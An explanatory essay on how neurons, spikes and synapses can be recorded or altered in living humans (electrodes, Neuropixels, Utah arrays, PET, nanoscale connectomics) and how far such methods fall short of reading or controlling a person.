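# What neuroscience can measure and alter in a living human brain, and how far that allows control of a person

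## What there is in a brain to measure or change

The human brain works through electrical and chemical signals among tens of billions of nerve cells. Neuroscientists and doctors can pick up some of these signals with electrodes in the tissue or with scanners and sensors outside the skull. They can also change some of them with electric current, magnetic pulses, ultrasound or drugs. Most of this work is medical, such as helping paralysed people communicate or relieving the tremor of Parkinson's disease. But the same methods have also led to more alarming claims that a company, a government or an AI system can read a person's thoughts or steer what the person does. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of what is physically there to read or steer.

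### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a nerve cell that passes signals to other cells. It receives signals mostly through short branches and sends them along a single fibre, the axon. A resting neuron has a small voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, sodium ions rush in, potassium ions flow out, and the voltage jumps and recovers within about a millisecond. This pulse is called a spike, or action potential. Its size is much the same however far the input exceeds the threshold, so a neuron conveys information by when and how often it fires. A spike takes less than a tenth of a millisecond to travel down the shortest axons and more than 100 milliseconds in some long, uninsulated ones, according to BioNumbers' *Conduction delays in the mammalian nervous system*.

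At its far end the axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. Most synapses are chemical, with a gap that *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) puts at 20 to 40 nanometres. When a spike arrives, calcium enters the axon's terminal and triggers the release of a chemical called glutamate, which drifts across the gap and binds to receptors that let current into the receiving cell (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025, *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*). Chemicals that carry signals between neurons in this way are called neurotransmitters. Glutamate makes the receiving neuron more likely to spike, and GABA, another common neurotransmitter, usually makes it less likely. A single synapse rarely determines whether a neuron fires, because that depends on the running sum of its inputs. Eichler and colleagues cite a model-based estimate of 20,000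 to 30,000 excitatory synapses on one neuron in the upper layers of the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

Most papers give the number of neurons in a human brain as 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that a sample that small only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same method on five elderly women's brains and counted about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. Roughly a fifth of the neurons, 16 billion, are in the cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

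The textbook figure for synapses in the whole brain is 100 trillion. This is best taken as an order of magnitude, since *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion for the neocortex alone (nearly all of the cortex), based on electron-microscope samples from five young men's brains. Densities may be more useful than totals. *Of mice and men* reports about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, the part beside the ear. For the top layer of the same region, *Ultrastructural sublaminar-specific diversity of excitatory synaptic boutons in layer 1* reports about 526 million synapses per cubic millimetre. A method accurate to the millimetre can therefore still take in tens of thousands of neurons and hundreds of millions of synapses at once.

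Glutamate and GABA mostly act quickly and locally, while neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline have slower and wider effects. The textbook chapter *Neurophysiology* defines neuromodulation as a change in signalling inside the receiving neuron that alters how the cell grows, connects or responds, whereas ordinary excitation or inhibition ends within a few milliseconds. Small groups of cells deep in the brain release neuromodulators over large areas, and the effects can last for minutes or longer. Alertness, mood and motivation depend heavily on these chemicals, which is why so many psychiatric and recreational drugs act on them. Such a drug changes how an enormous number of synapses work at once and cannot target only those that hold a particular memory.

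Synapses also change with use, over periods from milliseconds to years, and neuroscientists think the lasting changes underlie learning and memory. Eichler and colleagues report that in the rodent cortex, a synapse typically strengthens if a spike reaches it about 10 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if the order is reversed. Most of this knowledge comes from animals, and neuroscientists don't yet know how closely adult human synapses follow the same rules.

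A brain contains two things to measure or change. One is activity, meaning the spikes and currents of the moment. The other is the pattern of connections and their strengths, which outlasts the moment and holds what the person has learned. For example, a sleeping woman still knows her mother's name, even though a recording of her spikes that night may contain no trace of it.

### From a question to an answer

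It is easiest to see how these parts work together in a short event, such as answering a question. For *A speech planning network for interactive language use* (2022), Castellucci, Kovach and colleagues questioned eight neurosurgical patients who had grids of electrodes on the surface of the brain's left half. They asked, for example, which familiar word is the opposite of "soft", and varied whether the key word came in the middle of the question or at the end. When it came in the middle, patients could start preparing while still listening, and their median answer came 495 milliseconds after the question, compared with 782 milliseconds when it came at the end.

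The sound of the question sets off spikes in the inner ear, which pass through several relays to the auditory cortex in the temporal lobe. Electrodes over areas that process speech sounds recorded activity for as long as the experimenter was talking. A different set, mostly over two patches of the frontal lobe, recorded activity that began immediately after the key word and generally died down before the patient spoke. A third set, largely over the areas that move the mouth and throat, recorded activity during the answer.

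These phases use fairly separate areas of the brain. Of 790 usable electrodes, 253 responded in at least one phase, and only 24% of those responded in more than one. The team calculated that this share would have been 44 to 49% if the functions blended into each other. Very few electrodes (4.6%) responded to listening, probably because the grids covered little of the auditory cortex.

Each of these electrodes pools the activity of a great many cells. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded 287 single neurons in a nearby part of the frontal lobe. The recordings came from 13 other patients, who listened to sentences while awake during brain surgery. Forty-eight of the neurons responded selectively to a category of meaning, such as food or animals. This selectivity depended partly on context. When some of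 the patients heard the same words in scrambled order, average selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 means a cell responds to one category only.

In *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) recorded 272 neurons in five people who were speaking. In nearly half of the neurons, activity in the half second before a word varied with the sounds in that word. Three of the patients also listened to words, and only 10 of 126 neurons were selective for speech sounds during both listening and planning. Both studies suggest that each cell carries a little information about a sound or a kind of meaning, so identifying a word requires combining information from many cells.

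Even repeating a word involves many areas of the brain, and deciding whether to sign a contract probably involves at least as many. In the nineteenth-century account of repetition, the signal passed through four areas of the left hemisphere, but *Degeneracy in the neurological model of auditory speech repetition* notes that later studies found activity in many other areas. Awana, Berthier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the neural patterns of verbal repetition*, pooled 19 scanning experiments in which people repeated words and found nine clusters of consistent activity. Five of the nine remained whichever single experiment the team left out: one in each temporal lobe, one on each side in the areas for movement and touch, and one on the inner face of the frontal lobes.

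### Measuring, decoding and predicting

Press reports tend to use "mind reading" for measuring, decoding and predicting alike. Measuring means getting a signal, such as the number of spikes at an electrode in half a second. Decoding means working out from the signal what the person is seeing, hearing, saying or doing. Predicting means stating what the person will do before they do it.

A decoder is a model that infers something about a person from their brain activity, such as what they are seeing or hearing. Researchers fit it to examples where they know both the brain activity and the right answer, then test it on examples they have held back. An encoding model predicts brain activity from what the person sees, hears or reads. Khanna and colleagues' encoding model predicts it from the sounds the person is about to produce.

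An invented case with two choices shows how the two relate. A person presses a left or a right button, equally often, while an electrode follows one neuron. In the half second before a press the neuron fires 12 spikes on average if the press is going to be left and 8 if it is going to be right, with random scatter from press to press. Those two averages are already a small encoding model. Bayes' rule turns it into a decoder. If the scatter follows a Poisson distribution, a common first approximation for spike counts, then after *k* spikes

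odds of left = (prior odds of left) × (12/8)^*k* × e^−(12−8)

If a left press was as likely as not beforehand, eleven spikes make the odds of left about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 61%. The break-even point is just below ten spikes, so a decoder that classifies a press as left at ten or more will be correct on about 74% of presses.

How good 74% is depends on the chance level, the score that guessing would reach without brain data. Here chance is 50%, so the neuron's activity carries some information about which side the person presses. The researchers would still need enough trials to make luck an unlikely explanation, because coin-tossing gets 14 or more out of 20 about 6% of the time, but 70 or more out of 100 only about once in 25,000 attempts. Now suppose that the person presses left 80% of the time. Always answering "left" scores 80% without any brain data, which beats the decoder's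 new score of about 75%. A decoder that builds the habit into the prior odds reaches about 83%. That is higher than the original 74%, but the brain data add only three points to the 80% available without them.

Jamali and colleagues used the meaning-selective cells in their main set of recordings to identify the category of a heard word, and were right 31% of the time. Chance is 11% with nine categories, so this is far better than guessing but still wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Khanna and colleagues scored 0.75 for the sounds of upcoming words, against 0.48 for chance. Their score can be read as how often the decoder, given one word that contains a certain sound and one that does not, ranks the two correctly.

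Khanna and colleagues' result is also a prediction, since the activity came before the word. But it reached only half a second ahead, and it worked because the brain was already preparing speech. Whether someone will change jobs next spring depends partly on conversations and events that have not happened yet, and I expect a forecaster could predict it better from the person's emails than from recordings of her neurons.

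### Degrees of influence, and what a controller would need

"Control" is just as loose a word as "mind reading", and it helps to separate four degrees of influence.

- To disturb is to disrupt a function. Someone calls out random numbers while a cashier is counting notes, and the cashier loses her place.
- To bias is to shift the odds of a response. A shop that puts chocolate beside the till sells more of it, although most customers still walk past.
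- To direct is to produce a chosen act. A doctor taps below the kneecap and the leg kicks.
- To control is to make a person pursue chosen goals over time. A swindler convinces a widower that she loves him, and for a year he sends her money, makes up stories for his bank and finds another way to pay whenever the bank blocks a transfer.

A large effect on the brain does not necessarily give much control over the person. An epileptic seizure is about as drastic as an effect on the brain can be, but it does not direct what the person thinks or does. *A frontal cortical network is critical for language planning during spoken interaction* describes electrical stimulation during the same kind of question-and-answer task that Castellucci and colleagues used. Current applied to the frontal planning areas caused errors and slower answers. It disturbed the planning without supplying an answer of the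 experimenters' choosing.

The gap between directing and controlling is probably the widest. The widower gets around the bank because he uses his own intelligence to do what the swindler wants. Someone who could only trigger separate acts would have to choose each one and adjust to whatever happened next. The alternative is to change what the person wants, which presumably means changing a great many synapses in a specific way.

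A would-be controller who worked through the brain would have to do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Get access to the brain, through surgery, a wearable device or a scanner, or at least through what the person sees and hears.
2. Record enough of the right activity, for long enough.
3. Decode the recording well above the chance level, outside the laboratory as well as in it.
4. Predict what the person will do, both if left alone and in response to a given intervention.
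5. Alter activity or synapses so that the chosen behaviour follows, and keep this up as the person and the circumstances change.
6. Do all of it in enough people to matter.

Aims short of controlling a person require fewer steps. Disturbing someone, for example, requires access to the brain and a way to alter its activity, but no decoding. A swindler can manipulate a widower without electrodes because he tells her what he is thinking when she asks.

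## Recording single neurons in a living person

An electrode has to come within roughly a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron to pick out its spikes, so recording single neurons means opening the skull and putting the electrode into the brain. Doctors do this only in people who need brain surgery anyway or who have volunteered to test an implant. The medical purpose largely determines which part of the brain researchers can record.

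### Who takes part

Most of the surgical patients have epilepsy, a tumour or a movement disorder. A study at a London hospital, listed in the ISRCTN trial registry, records only from cortex that the surgeon is going to remove or has to pass through to reach a deep tumour or place an implant. Brown, Okorokova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Density Multi-Depth Human Recordings Using 45 mm Long Neuropixels Probes*, followed much the same rule with nine patients. They inserted the probe into tissue that was due to be removed or, in patients receiving electrodes for deep brain stimulation, a treatment that sends electrical pulses into deep structures, along the path the surgeon had already planned.

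This gave the team recordings from the hippocampus, which lies deep in the temporal lobe and is essential for forming new memories, and from a few other places. All nine recordings came from the non-dominant half of the brain, which is usually less involved in language. Seven of the patients were under general anaesthesia. The longest recording lasted about 22 minutes, because the team limited itself to half an hour per operation, including setup.

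Tissue that a surgeon removes is also often abnormal. Silva, Marathe and colleagues (2026), in *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges*, recorded 1,152 neurons in cortex that doctors had identified as part of the source of patients' seizures. Most of the neurons that took part in brief epileptic discharges also carried information about what the patient was doing or perceiving. Researchers can therefore still learn something about ordinary thought from such tissue, but it is harder to say how far the results extend to healthy brains.

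Most of the trial volunteers have paralysis, and they live with an implant for years. *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* (Hahn, Stein and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 14 volunteers in BrainGate, a US research programme that began enrolling in 2004. Nineteen of their 20 implants were in the patch of motor cortex that controls the hand. Neuroscientists therefore have years of single-neuron recordings from that patch, but only minutes or days of recordings from most other areas they have reached.

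### From a voltage to a single unit

For a recording during surgery, Brown and colleagues screw the probe into a holder and mount it on a surgical robot or a metal frame. They lower it to a planned depth, using millimetre marks to check how far it has gone. Needles in the scalp provide a reference voltage. The signals are so small that the team switched the anaesthetic pump to battery power, unplugged the robot and put every phone in the operating theatre into airplane mode.

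The electrode stays outside the cells. When a nearby neuron spikes, the ions crossing its membrane cause a brief dip in the surrounding voltage, which fades quickly with distance. An electrode can pick up several neurons at once, along with the slower combined activity of thousands more and electrical noise from the room. Turning this into a list of spikes takes several steps:

1. **Filter.** Hahn and colleagues kept only the part of the signal between 250 and 5,000 cycles per second. This removes the slow combined activity and keeps the sharp dips.
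2. **Subtract shared noise.** Interference tends to reach many electrodes together, so software estimates the shared part from the other electrodes and removes it.
3. **Detect.** The software marks a possible spike wherever the voltage falls past a threshold, which Hahn and colleagues set at 4.5 times the usual scatter. If the noise followed a normal distribution, a channel sampled 15,000 times a second would cross that line by chance about once every 20 seconds. The team counted an electrode as working only if it registered at least two crossings a second.
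4. **Sort.** Spikes from one neuron tend to have the same shape and the same relative size on neighbouring electrodes. A program groups them on that basis, and a specialist usually checks the groups by hand. A group that seems to come from one neuron is a single unit. Brown and colleagues classified groups that they could not separate any further as "multi-unit activity".

Packing electrodes closely together helps with sorting, since two electrodes see the same spike from different positions. But they then cover less tissue between them. Meszéna, Fadel and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode*, express the trade-off as

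*N* = *p* × (*V*₁ + 2*G* × *V*₂)

where *N* is the number of good units, *V*₁ the volume of tissue within range of one electrode only, *V*₂ the volume within range of two, and *p* the density of sortable neurons for a single electrode. *G* measures how much the second view helps. At *G* = 1 the gain exactly makes up for the lost volume, and above 1 some overlap is worth having. The best spacing then lies between about 0.76 and 1 times the distance at which an electrode can pick up a sortable spike. The team tested this by discarding channels from dense recordings in rats, mice and people, and estimated that good spacing could raise the yield per electrode by a factor of 1.7 to 3.75. They had only two suitable human recordings, so the human optimum is less certain than the general result.

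### Wires, grids, threads and probes

The oldest tools are fine metal wires and needles, each of which picks up a few cells. Neuropixels, a newer silicon probe, carries hundreds of tiny electrodes. Jamali and colleagues used both kinds of tool in their study of word meaning, which allows a rough comparison. Tungsten needles recorded 133 units over 18 sessions, about seven per session, and Neuropixels recorded 154 over three sessions, about 51 per session.

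The standard long-term implant is the Utah array, a small grid of silicon needles that usually has 64 or 96 electrodes. One volunteer in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* has four 64-electrode arrays with needles 1.5 millimetres long. The surgeon can choose where to place the grid, but each needle then records whichever neurons are near its tip.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, instead uses flexible threads, which can move with the brain more easily than stiff needles. Its device has about a thousand electrodes. In May 2026, a surgical team in Toronto inserted the threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without cutting it open, according to Road to VR's *Elon Musk’s Brain-chip Startup Aims for Scalability with New Transdural Procedure*.

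Neuropixels probes record the most neurons from one place. Brown and colleagues used a version 45 millimetres long and about an eighth of a millimetre wide, with 4,416 recording sites. Only 384 sites can record at the same time, so the team has to choose between covering a short stretch densely and a long one sparsely. The original probe, made for rodents, was too fragile for human use, and The Transmitter's *Probe captures neuronal conversations in people* describes how researchers gave it a thicker shank. *Large-scale neural recordings with single neuron resolution using Neuropixels probes* reports that, in the best case, they recorded more than 200 single units at once with the thicker probe. Chung, Sellers and colleagues (2022), in *High-density single-unit human cortical recordings using the Neuropixels probe*, got 596 units from 11 recordings, an average of 54 per recording.

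These recordings used to come from a few American hospitals. *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow* (Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings in the United Kingdom from six patients who were having a tube fitted to drain fluid from the brain. The recording added 30 minutes to each operation and caused no adverse events. At first the surgical navigation system interfered with the signal and the hardware was unstable, but the yield rose as the team fixed these problems, reaching 146 manually checked units. The method is becoming easier to copy, but it can still be used only in patients who need brain surgery for another reason.

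Headlines about record numbers of electrodes usually concern a different kind of device, a thin film that lies on the surface of the brain. In April 2024, surgeons at Mount Sinai in New York temporarily placed four films made by Precision Neuroscience on one patient's brain. Together, the films had 4,096 electrodes and covered about eight square centimetres, according to Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience deploys 4,096 electrodes in brain-computer interface procedure*. Mount Sinai (2024) called this the most electrodes ever placed on a human brain, and no report from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe more. Two newer human reports cited in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* describe the use of 1,024 channels, again only briefly during surgery.

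*A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface* (2025) describes a larger device, a surface chip with 65,536 electrodes, of which up to 1,024 can record at once. Its developers tested it in pigs and monkeys. Tsinghua University's *4096-Channel Implantable Brain-Computer Interface Electrode Array* (2026) announces another surface device but does not report any use in people. A surface electrode mostly picks up the combined activity of many cells beneath it, so a film with 4,096 electrodes does not record 4,096 separate neurons and may not isolate any.

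### How recordings fail

A recording misses any neuron that stays silent throughout, and the only sign of this is that it finds fewer neurons than anatomy predicts. For example, a probe might pass through three millimetres of temporal cortex and pick up spikes from a tenth of a millimetre in front of it. About 1,200 neurons would be within range, given a density of about 25,700 per cubic millimetre. Silva and colleagues found between 14 and 189 per probe in that part of the brain. Some of the missing neurons were probably too faint to sort, and the probe may have damaged others, but many may not have fired enough. Chung and colleagues found that units took longer to produce their first spike in anaesthetised patients than in awake ones, so a short recording under anaesthesia is especially likely to miss cells.

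Sorting can also merge two neurons into one unit. A neuron can't fire again for a millisecond or two after each spike, so the usual check is to look for shorter gaps. A unit with many of them must contain more than one cell. But the check is weak for slow-firing neurons. Two unrelated cells that each fire five times a second will produce about 6,000 spikes in ten minutes, and only about 60 pairs of spikes will be less than two milliseconds apart. If one cell responds to food and its neighbour responds to animals, the merged unit will look like a single cell that responds to both. Meszéna and colleagues point out that the true source of each spike in a real recording is unknown, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures of quality.

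The brain also moves with each breath and heartbeat, and more when the patient coughs or talks. The sites on a Neuropixels probe are about 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) apart, so a small shift can carry a neuron from one site to another, and the software may count it as two units or lose it. A typical sign is a unit fading on one site while a similar one appears on a neighbouring site. Chung and colleagues found fewer units in recordings with more movement. Brown and colleagues reduced the problem by inserting the probe through a small hole instead of a large opening, and software can correct for some of the remaining movement.

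Implanted electrodes can record from human neurons for years, although people often assume that scar tissue ends their useful life within a year or two. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn, 2026), the published version of the BrainGate analysis, reports that an average of 35.6% of electrodes recorded spikes. The share fell by only seven percentage points over recording periods that lasted up to 7.3 years. In the 2025 preprint, more than half of the human arrays still had spikes on at least 20% of their electrodes over the first three years, compared with fewer than 15% of arrays in an earlier monkey study. Nobody knows why the human implants lasted longer.

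But some arrays did much worse than the average. One volunteer's array lost much of its signal after she knocked its connector against her headboard. Another never worked well, probably because tension on its wires had left the needle tips lying on the cortex instead of in it. Two more declined suddenly for unknown reasons. A wider survey of Utah arrays, quoted in *Mechanical characterization of vertically aligned carbon nanotube forest microelectrodes for neural interfacing*, found that 16 of 55 kept at least 40% of their electrodes working for over 800 days. Hahn and colleagues used a less strict standard, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

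Scar tissue does form around the array's needles, and it can thicken from the strain of a stiff array rubbing against soft tissue as the brain moves. *Finite element model predicts micromotion-induced strain profiles* models this strain on a computer, and the predicted strain was greatest around the electrodes at the edges and corners. In human motor cortex, signals tended to be weaker where the predicted strain was higher. Hahn and colleagues saw spikes shrink over the years, but the background noise shrank at about the same rate, so the spikes stayed nearly as easy to detect. They suspect worn insulation was partly responsible.

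Flexible threads should cause less strain, but they can slip out. Neuralink disclosed in 2024 that some threads had pulled back from its first patient's brain in the weeks after surgery, which left fewer working electrodes. The company changed its software to make better use of the remaining signals. Another company, Paradromics (2026), says its implants have recorded stably in two sheep for more than four years without moving.

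### What single cells have shown

The best-known discovery from recording single human neurons came from epilepsy patients with fine wires implanted in and around the hippocampus. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported cells that responded to a particular person or place across very different pictures. One fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, but hardly at all for other people. Neuroscientists now call such cells "concept cells".

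A great many cells probably respond to Halle Berry, so this finding does not mean that the brain keeps one cell for each person it knows. The researchers sampled a tiny fraction of the cells in the area and showed roughly a hundred pictures at a time. If only one cell in the whole brain had responded to her, they would almost certainly have missed it. Each cell that responds to her may also respond to other things that nobody showed. Researchers have to show many pictures and see which cells respond, because they cannot go straight to the cell for a chosen idea.

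The meaning-selective cells that Jamali and colleagues found in the frontal lobe responded to broad categories rather than particular people. Of the 19 that the team recorded with tungsten needles, 16 responded to just one category. The cells followed meaning and not sound, because their activity differed more between words like "sun" and "son" than between different-sounding words with similar meanings. In another test, 27 of 48 neurons distinguished real words from invented ones such as "blicket". The team also fitted a decoder to activity during separate sentences and tried it on short stories. Using only nine selective cells, it identified the category of a word 28% of the time, still well above chance. The stories contained many new words, so the decoder was not just matching particular recordings, but it was still far from identifying which word the patient heard.

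In Silva and colleagues' recordings, changes in neurons' firing also predicted epileptic discharges in nearby tissue up to a second before they happened. Such predictions could eventually help doctors time electrical stimulation to prevent the discharges. But each discharge is an abnormal burst in one small patch of cortex, so we can infer little from this about whether recordings could predict a decision.

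### How much of the brain this covers

A device that could follow 1,000 neurons at once, about five times the number in the best human Neuropixels recordings, would record one in 86 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The same fraction of the world's population would be about 95 people. A sample that small can be informative if it is well chosen, as in an opinion poll, but the neurons on one probe are all close together, like 95 people who live on the same street.

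The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown steadily for decades. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* keeps a running tally and puts the doubling time at about seven years. The original estimate, by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording in 2011, was 7.4 years, and Stevenson later revised it to six, according to xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021). Getting from 1,000 neurons to all 86 billion takes

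log₂(86,000,000,000 / 1,000) ≈ 26.4 doublings

At 7.4 years per doubling, that would take 195 years, and at six years it would take 158. *NeuroAI for AI Safety (2024)* fitted the recordings made since 1990 and got a doubling time of 5.2 years, which would shorten the wait to 137 years. A tenfold error in the starting point changes the answer by only about 20 years at the six-year rate. However, most of the records behind these trends come from animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) puts the most that electrodes can record at several thousand neurons, many times the human figure.

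Progress could be much slower than the trend, because probes take up room. At 200 neurons each, recording the whole brain would take 430 million Neuropixels probes. Even the short version, with a shank about a centimetre long, displaces 0.15 cubic millimetres of tissue, so together they would fill about 65 litres, roughly fifty times the volume of a human brain. Electrodes would have to take up far less space per neuron for the trend to continue until every neuron is recorded. They would also have to transmit the data, and Meszéna and colleagues note that wireless implants already have trouble doing this for large numbers of channels. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell coverage of larger brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

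Progress could also be much faster. The estimated doubling time has fallen, which may mean that progress is speeding up, as xcorr suggests. Optical methods, which use microscopes to watch neurons that light up when active, have improved more quickly than electrodes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* gives them a doubling time of 1.6 years, and they have reached about a million neurons in the mouse cortex. At that rate, reaching 86 billion would take 26 years. But these methods generally require putting fluorescent molecules into the neurons, often by altering their genes, and light scatters badly in deep tissue. A human brain is far thicker than a mouse's, so the trend in mice may not hold in humans.

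Some uses need only a small sample of neurons. Of the 14 BrainGate arrays that Hahn and colleagues could assess, each with at most 96 electrodes, 11 gave useful information about intended hand movements. Signal quality rose only with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 10 to 100 improved it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000 would. At that rate, the weaker arrays would need many orders of magnitude more electrodes to match an ordinary computer mouse.

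## Measuring synapses, in living people and in preserved tissue

Synapses, the connections between neurons, hold most of what a person has learned, and they are much harder to measure than spikes. A brain scan can show roughly how many synapses there are in one part of a living person's brain. To see individual synapses, researchers have to remove brain tissue and slice it.

### Estimates from brain scans

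Until recently, researchers could observe human synapses only in tissue from an operation or an autopsy, according to *PET Neuroimaging of Alzheimer's Disease*. Positron emission tomography (PET) now lets them estimate synapse density in a living person. The scan follows a radioactive chemical, or tracer, that binds to SV2A, a protein in the membranes of vesicles. Vesicles are the sacs that store neurotransmitters on the sending side of a synapse.

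*SV2A PET imaging in human neurodegenerative diseases* describes how chemists found a tracer. They began with levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, but it bound to SV2A too weakly. Of three related molecules they tried next, UCB-J worked best in monkeys. The version for scanning contains radioactive carbon-11, which loses half its activity about every 20 minutes, so a laboratory has to make the tracer shortly before the scan.

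After injection into a vein, UCB-J travels to the brain and sticks to SV2A. When a carbon-11 atom in the tracer decays, it releases a positron, the antimatter counterpart of an electron. The positron soon meets an electron, and the two annihilate, producing two gamma rays that travel in almost opposite directions. If detectors on both sides of the head register gamma rays at the same moment, the decay must have happened somewhere along the line between them. A computer combines millions of these lines into a map of where the tracer has collected.

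The map is blurry because the positron moves a little before it meets an electron and the gamma rays don't travel in exactly opposite directions. Even a good scanner has trouble separating points less than about three millimetres apart. A cube of cortex that size contains roughly four billion synapses, and the scan gives a single value for all of them. If learning a phone number added a million synapses to the cube, the signal would rise by 0.025%, far too little to detect. If it strengthened some synapses and weakened others, the signal might not change at all.

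The signal seems fairly reliable as a regional average. *Imaging biomarkers in neurodegeneration* reports that, in preclinical work, it closely followed the density of another synaptic protein across areas of grey matter. *Positron Emission Computed Tomography Imaging of Synaptic Vesicle Glycoprotein 2A* notes that it also stays stable when neurons fire more, so it reflects structure rather than current activity. But a scan can't distinguish a loss of synapses from a loss of SV2A in each synapse, and it combines the signals from excitatory and inhibitory synapses.

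Doctors mainly use these scans to study disease. In a study described in *PET Neuroimaging of Alzheimer's Disease*, people with Alzheimer's or milder memory problems had a 44% lower signal in the hippocampus than healthy people of the same age. Those with a lower signal tended to do worse on memory tests (correlation 0.56). *The Rise of Synaptic Density PET Imaging* reports a 45% reduction in the substantia nigra, a small area deep in the brain, in 12 people with Parkinson's disease. Tissue samples showed a reduction of only 17%, so the true size of the loss is uncertain.

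Other PET tracers bind to receptors. Raclopride, for example, binds to one type of dopamine receptor. Dopamine competes with it for those receptors, so the signal falls when neurons release more dopamine. From the change in signal, researchers can estimate how much dopamine release has changed in a region over tens of minutes, but the image has the same blur.

Magnetic resonance spectroscopy needs no tracer. In a strong magnetic field, hydrogen atoms give off radio waves at a frequency that depends slightly on which molecule they belong to. Glutamate and GABA each produce their own pattern, and its strength shows how much of the chemical is present. Both are so dilute compared with water that the scanner usually has to pool the signal from a block two or three centimetres wide for several minutes. Such a block can contain more than a trillion synapses. The result also includes glutamate that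 cells use for metabolism, so it doesn't measure signalling alone.

### Slicing and tracing a piece of cortex

In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues mapped about a cubic millimetre of human brain in enough detail to see its synapses. Surgeons had removed the tissue from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach the damaged hippocampus underneath. The sample looked normal under an ordinary microscope, but the team could not rule out subtle effects of her epilepsy or medication.

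The team fixed the tissue with chemicals soon after the operation, stained it with heavy metals that make cell membranes visible to an electron microscope, and set it in resin. They then cut it into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick, and collected them on tape. A microscope with 61 electron beams photographed every slice at four nanometres per pixel. The images of a single slice could take up more than 300 gigabytes.

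Software lined up the images and traced each cell through the stack. The tracing program starts from a point inside a cell and fills outwards until it reaches the membrane, like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program, but in three dimensions. This leaves many fragments, which the software joins if they seem to belong to the same cell. It can mistakenly split one cell into pieces or merge two cells into one. Joining fragments more readily reduces the splits but causes more mergers. In the version the team used for its analysis, people checked 104 neurons and corrected an average of 504 splits and 257 mergers in each.

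Another program detected about 150 million synapses. Checks by hand suggested that it had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones. The dataset takes up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) and includes 57,180 cells, of which 16,087 are neurons. Most of the others are glia, which support and insulate neurons. The density of neurons was about a third lower than earlier estimates for the same part of the brain, so even basic counts for human cortex are still unsettled.

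The map also revealed some unusually strong connections. When an axon connected to another cell, it formed just one synapse 96.5% of the time, but one axon formed 53 synapses with a single neighbour. Nobody knows what that connection did, because the map does not record the activity of the woman's neurons.

The MICrONS project recorded neurons' activity and mapped their synapses in the same cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results. Researchers showed the mouse videos of natural scenes and recorded the responses of more than 70,000 excitatory neurons over 14 sessions. They then sliced the tissue and reconstructed about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses, according to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus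 types*. A model trained on the recordings could predict structural features of a neuron, such as its cell type, from its responses. Reading a memory from preserved tissue would require the opposite inference, from structure to what the neurons represented.

### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

The only complete maps of adult brains so far, called connectomes, are of very small brains. FlyWire, an international project, has mapped all 139,255 neurons in the brain of a female fruit fly, and Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers the brain and nerve cord of a male. Checking the female's map took 33 person-years, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

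A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At the same resolution as the human sample, the images would take up

1.4 petabytes × 1,200,000 ≈ 1.7 zettabytes

or 1.7 billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for images with a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction. Compression can reduce this kind of data by up to 128 times, which would bring the total down to roughly 13 to 22 million terabytes. Storage would be expensive but is probably not the hardest part.

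Imaging is much harder to speed up. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best electron microscopes, which have 91 beams, at up to 200 million image points per second once downtime is included. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points at 10 nanometres each, so a single microscope would need

(1.2 × 10²¹) / (2 × 10⁸) = 6 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 190,000 years

Scanning a human brain in a decade would take 19,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost between $10 billion and $190 billion in total, excluding running costs. X-ray imaging is much faster. An Asian-Pacific collaboration has reached a cubic millimetre per minute, a rate that would cover a human brain in a little over two years. But its images have a resolution of 300 nanometres, about ten times the width of the gap in a synapse, so they can show cells and long fibres but not individual synapses.

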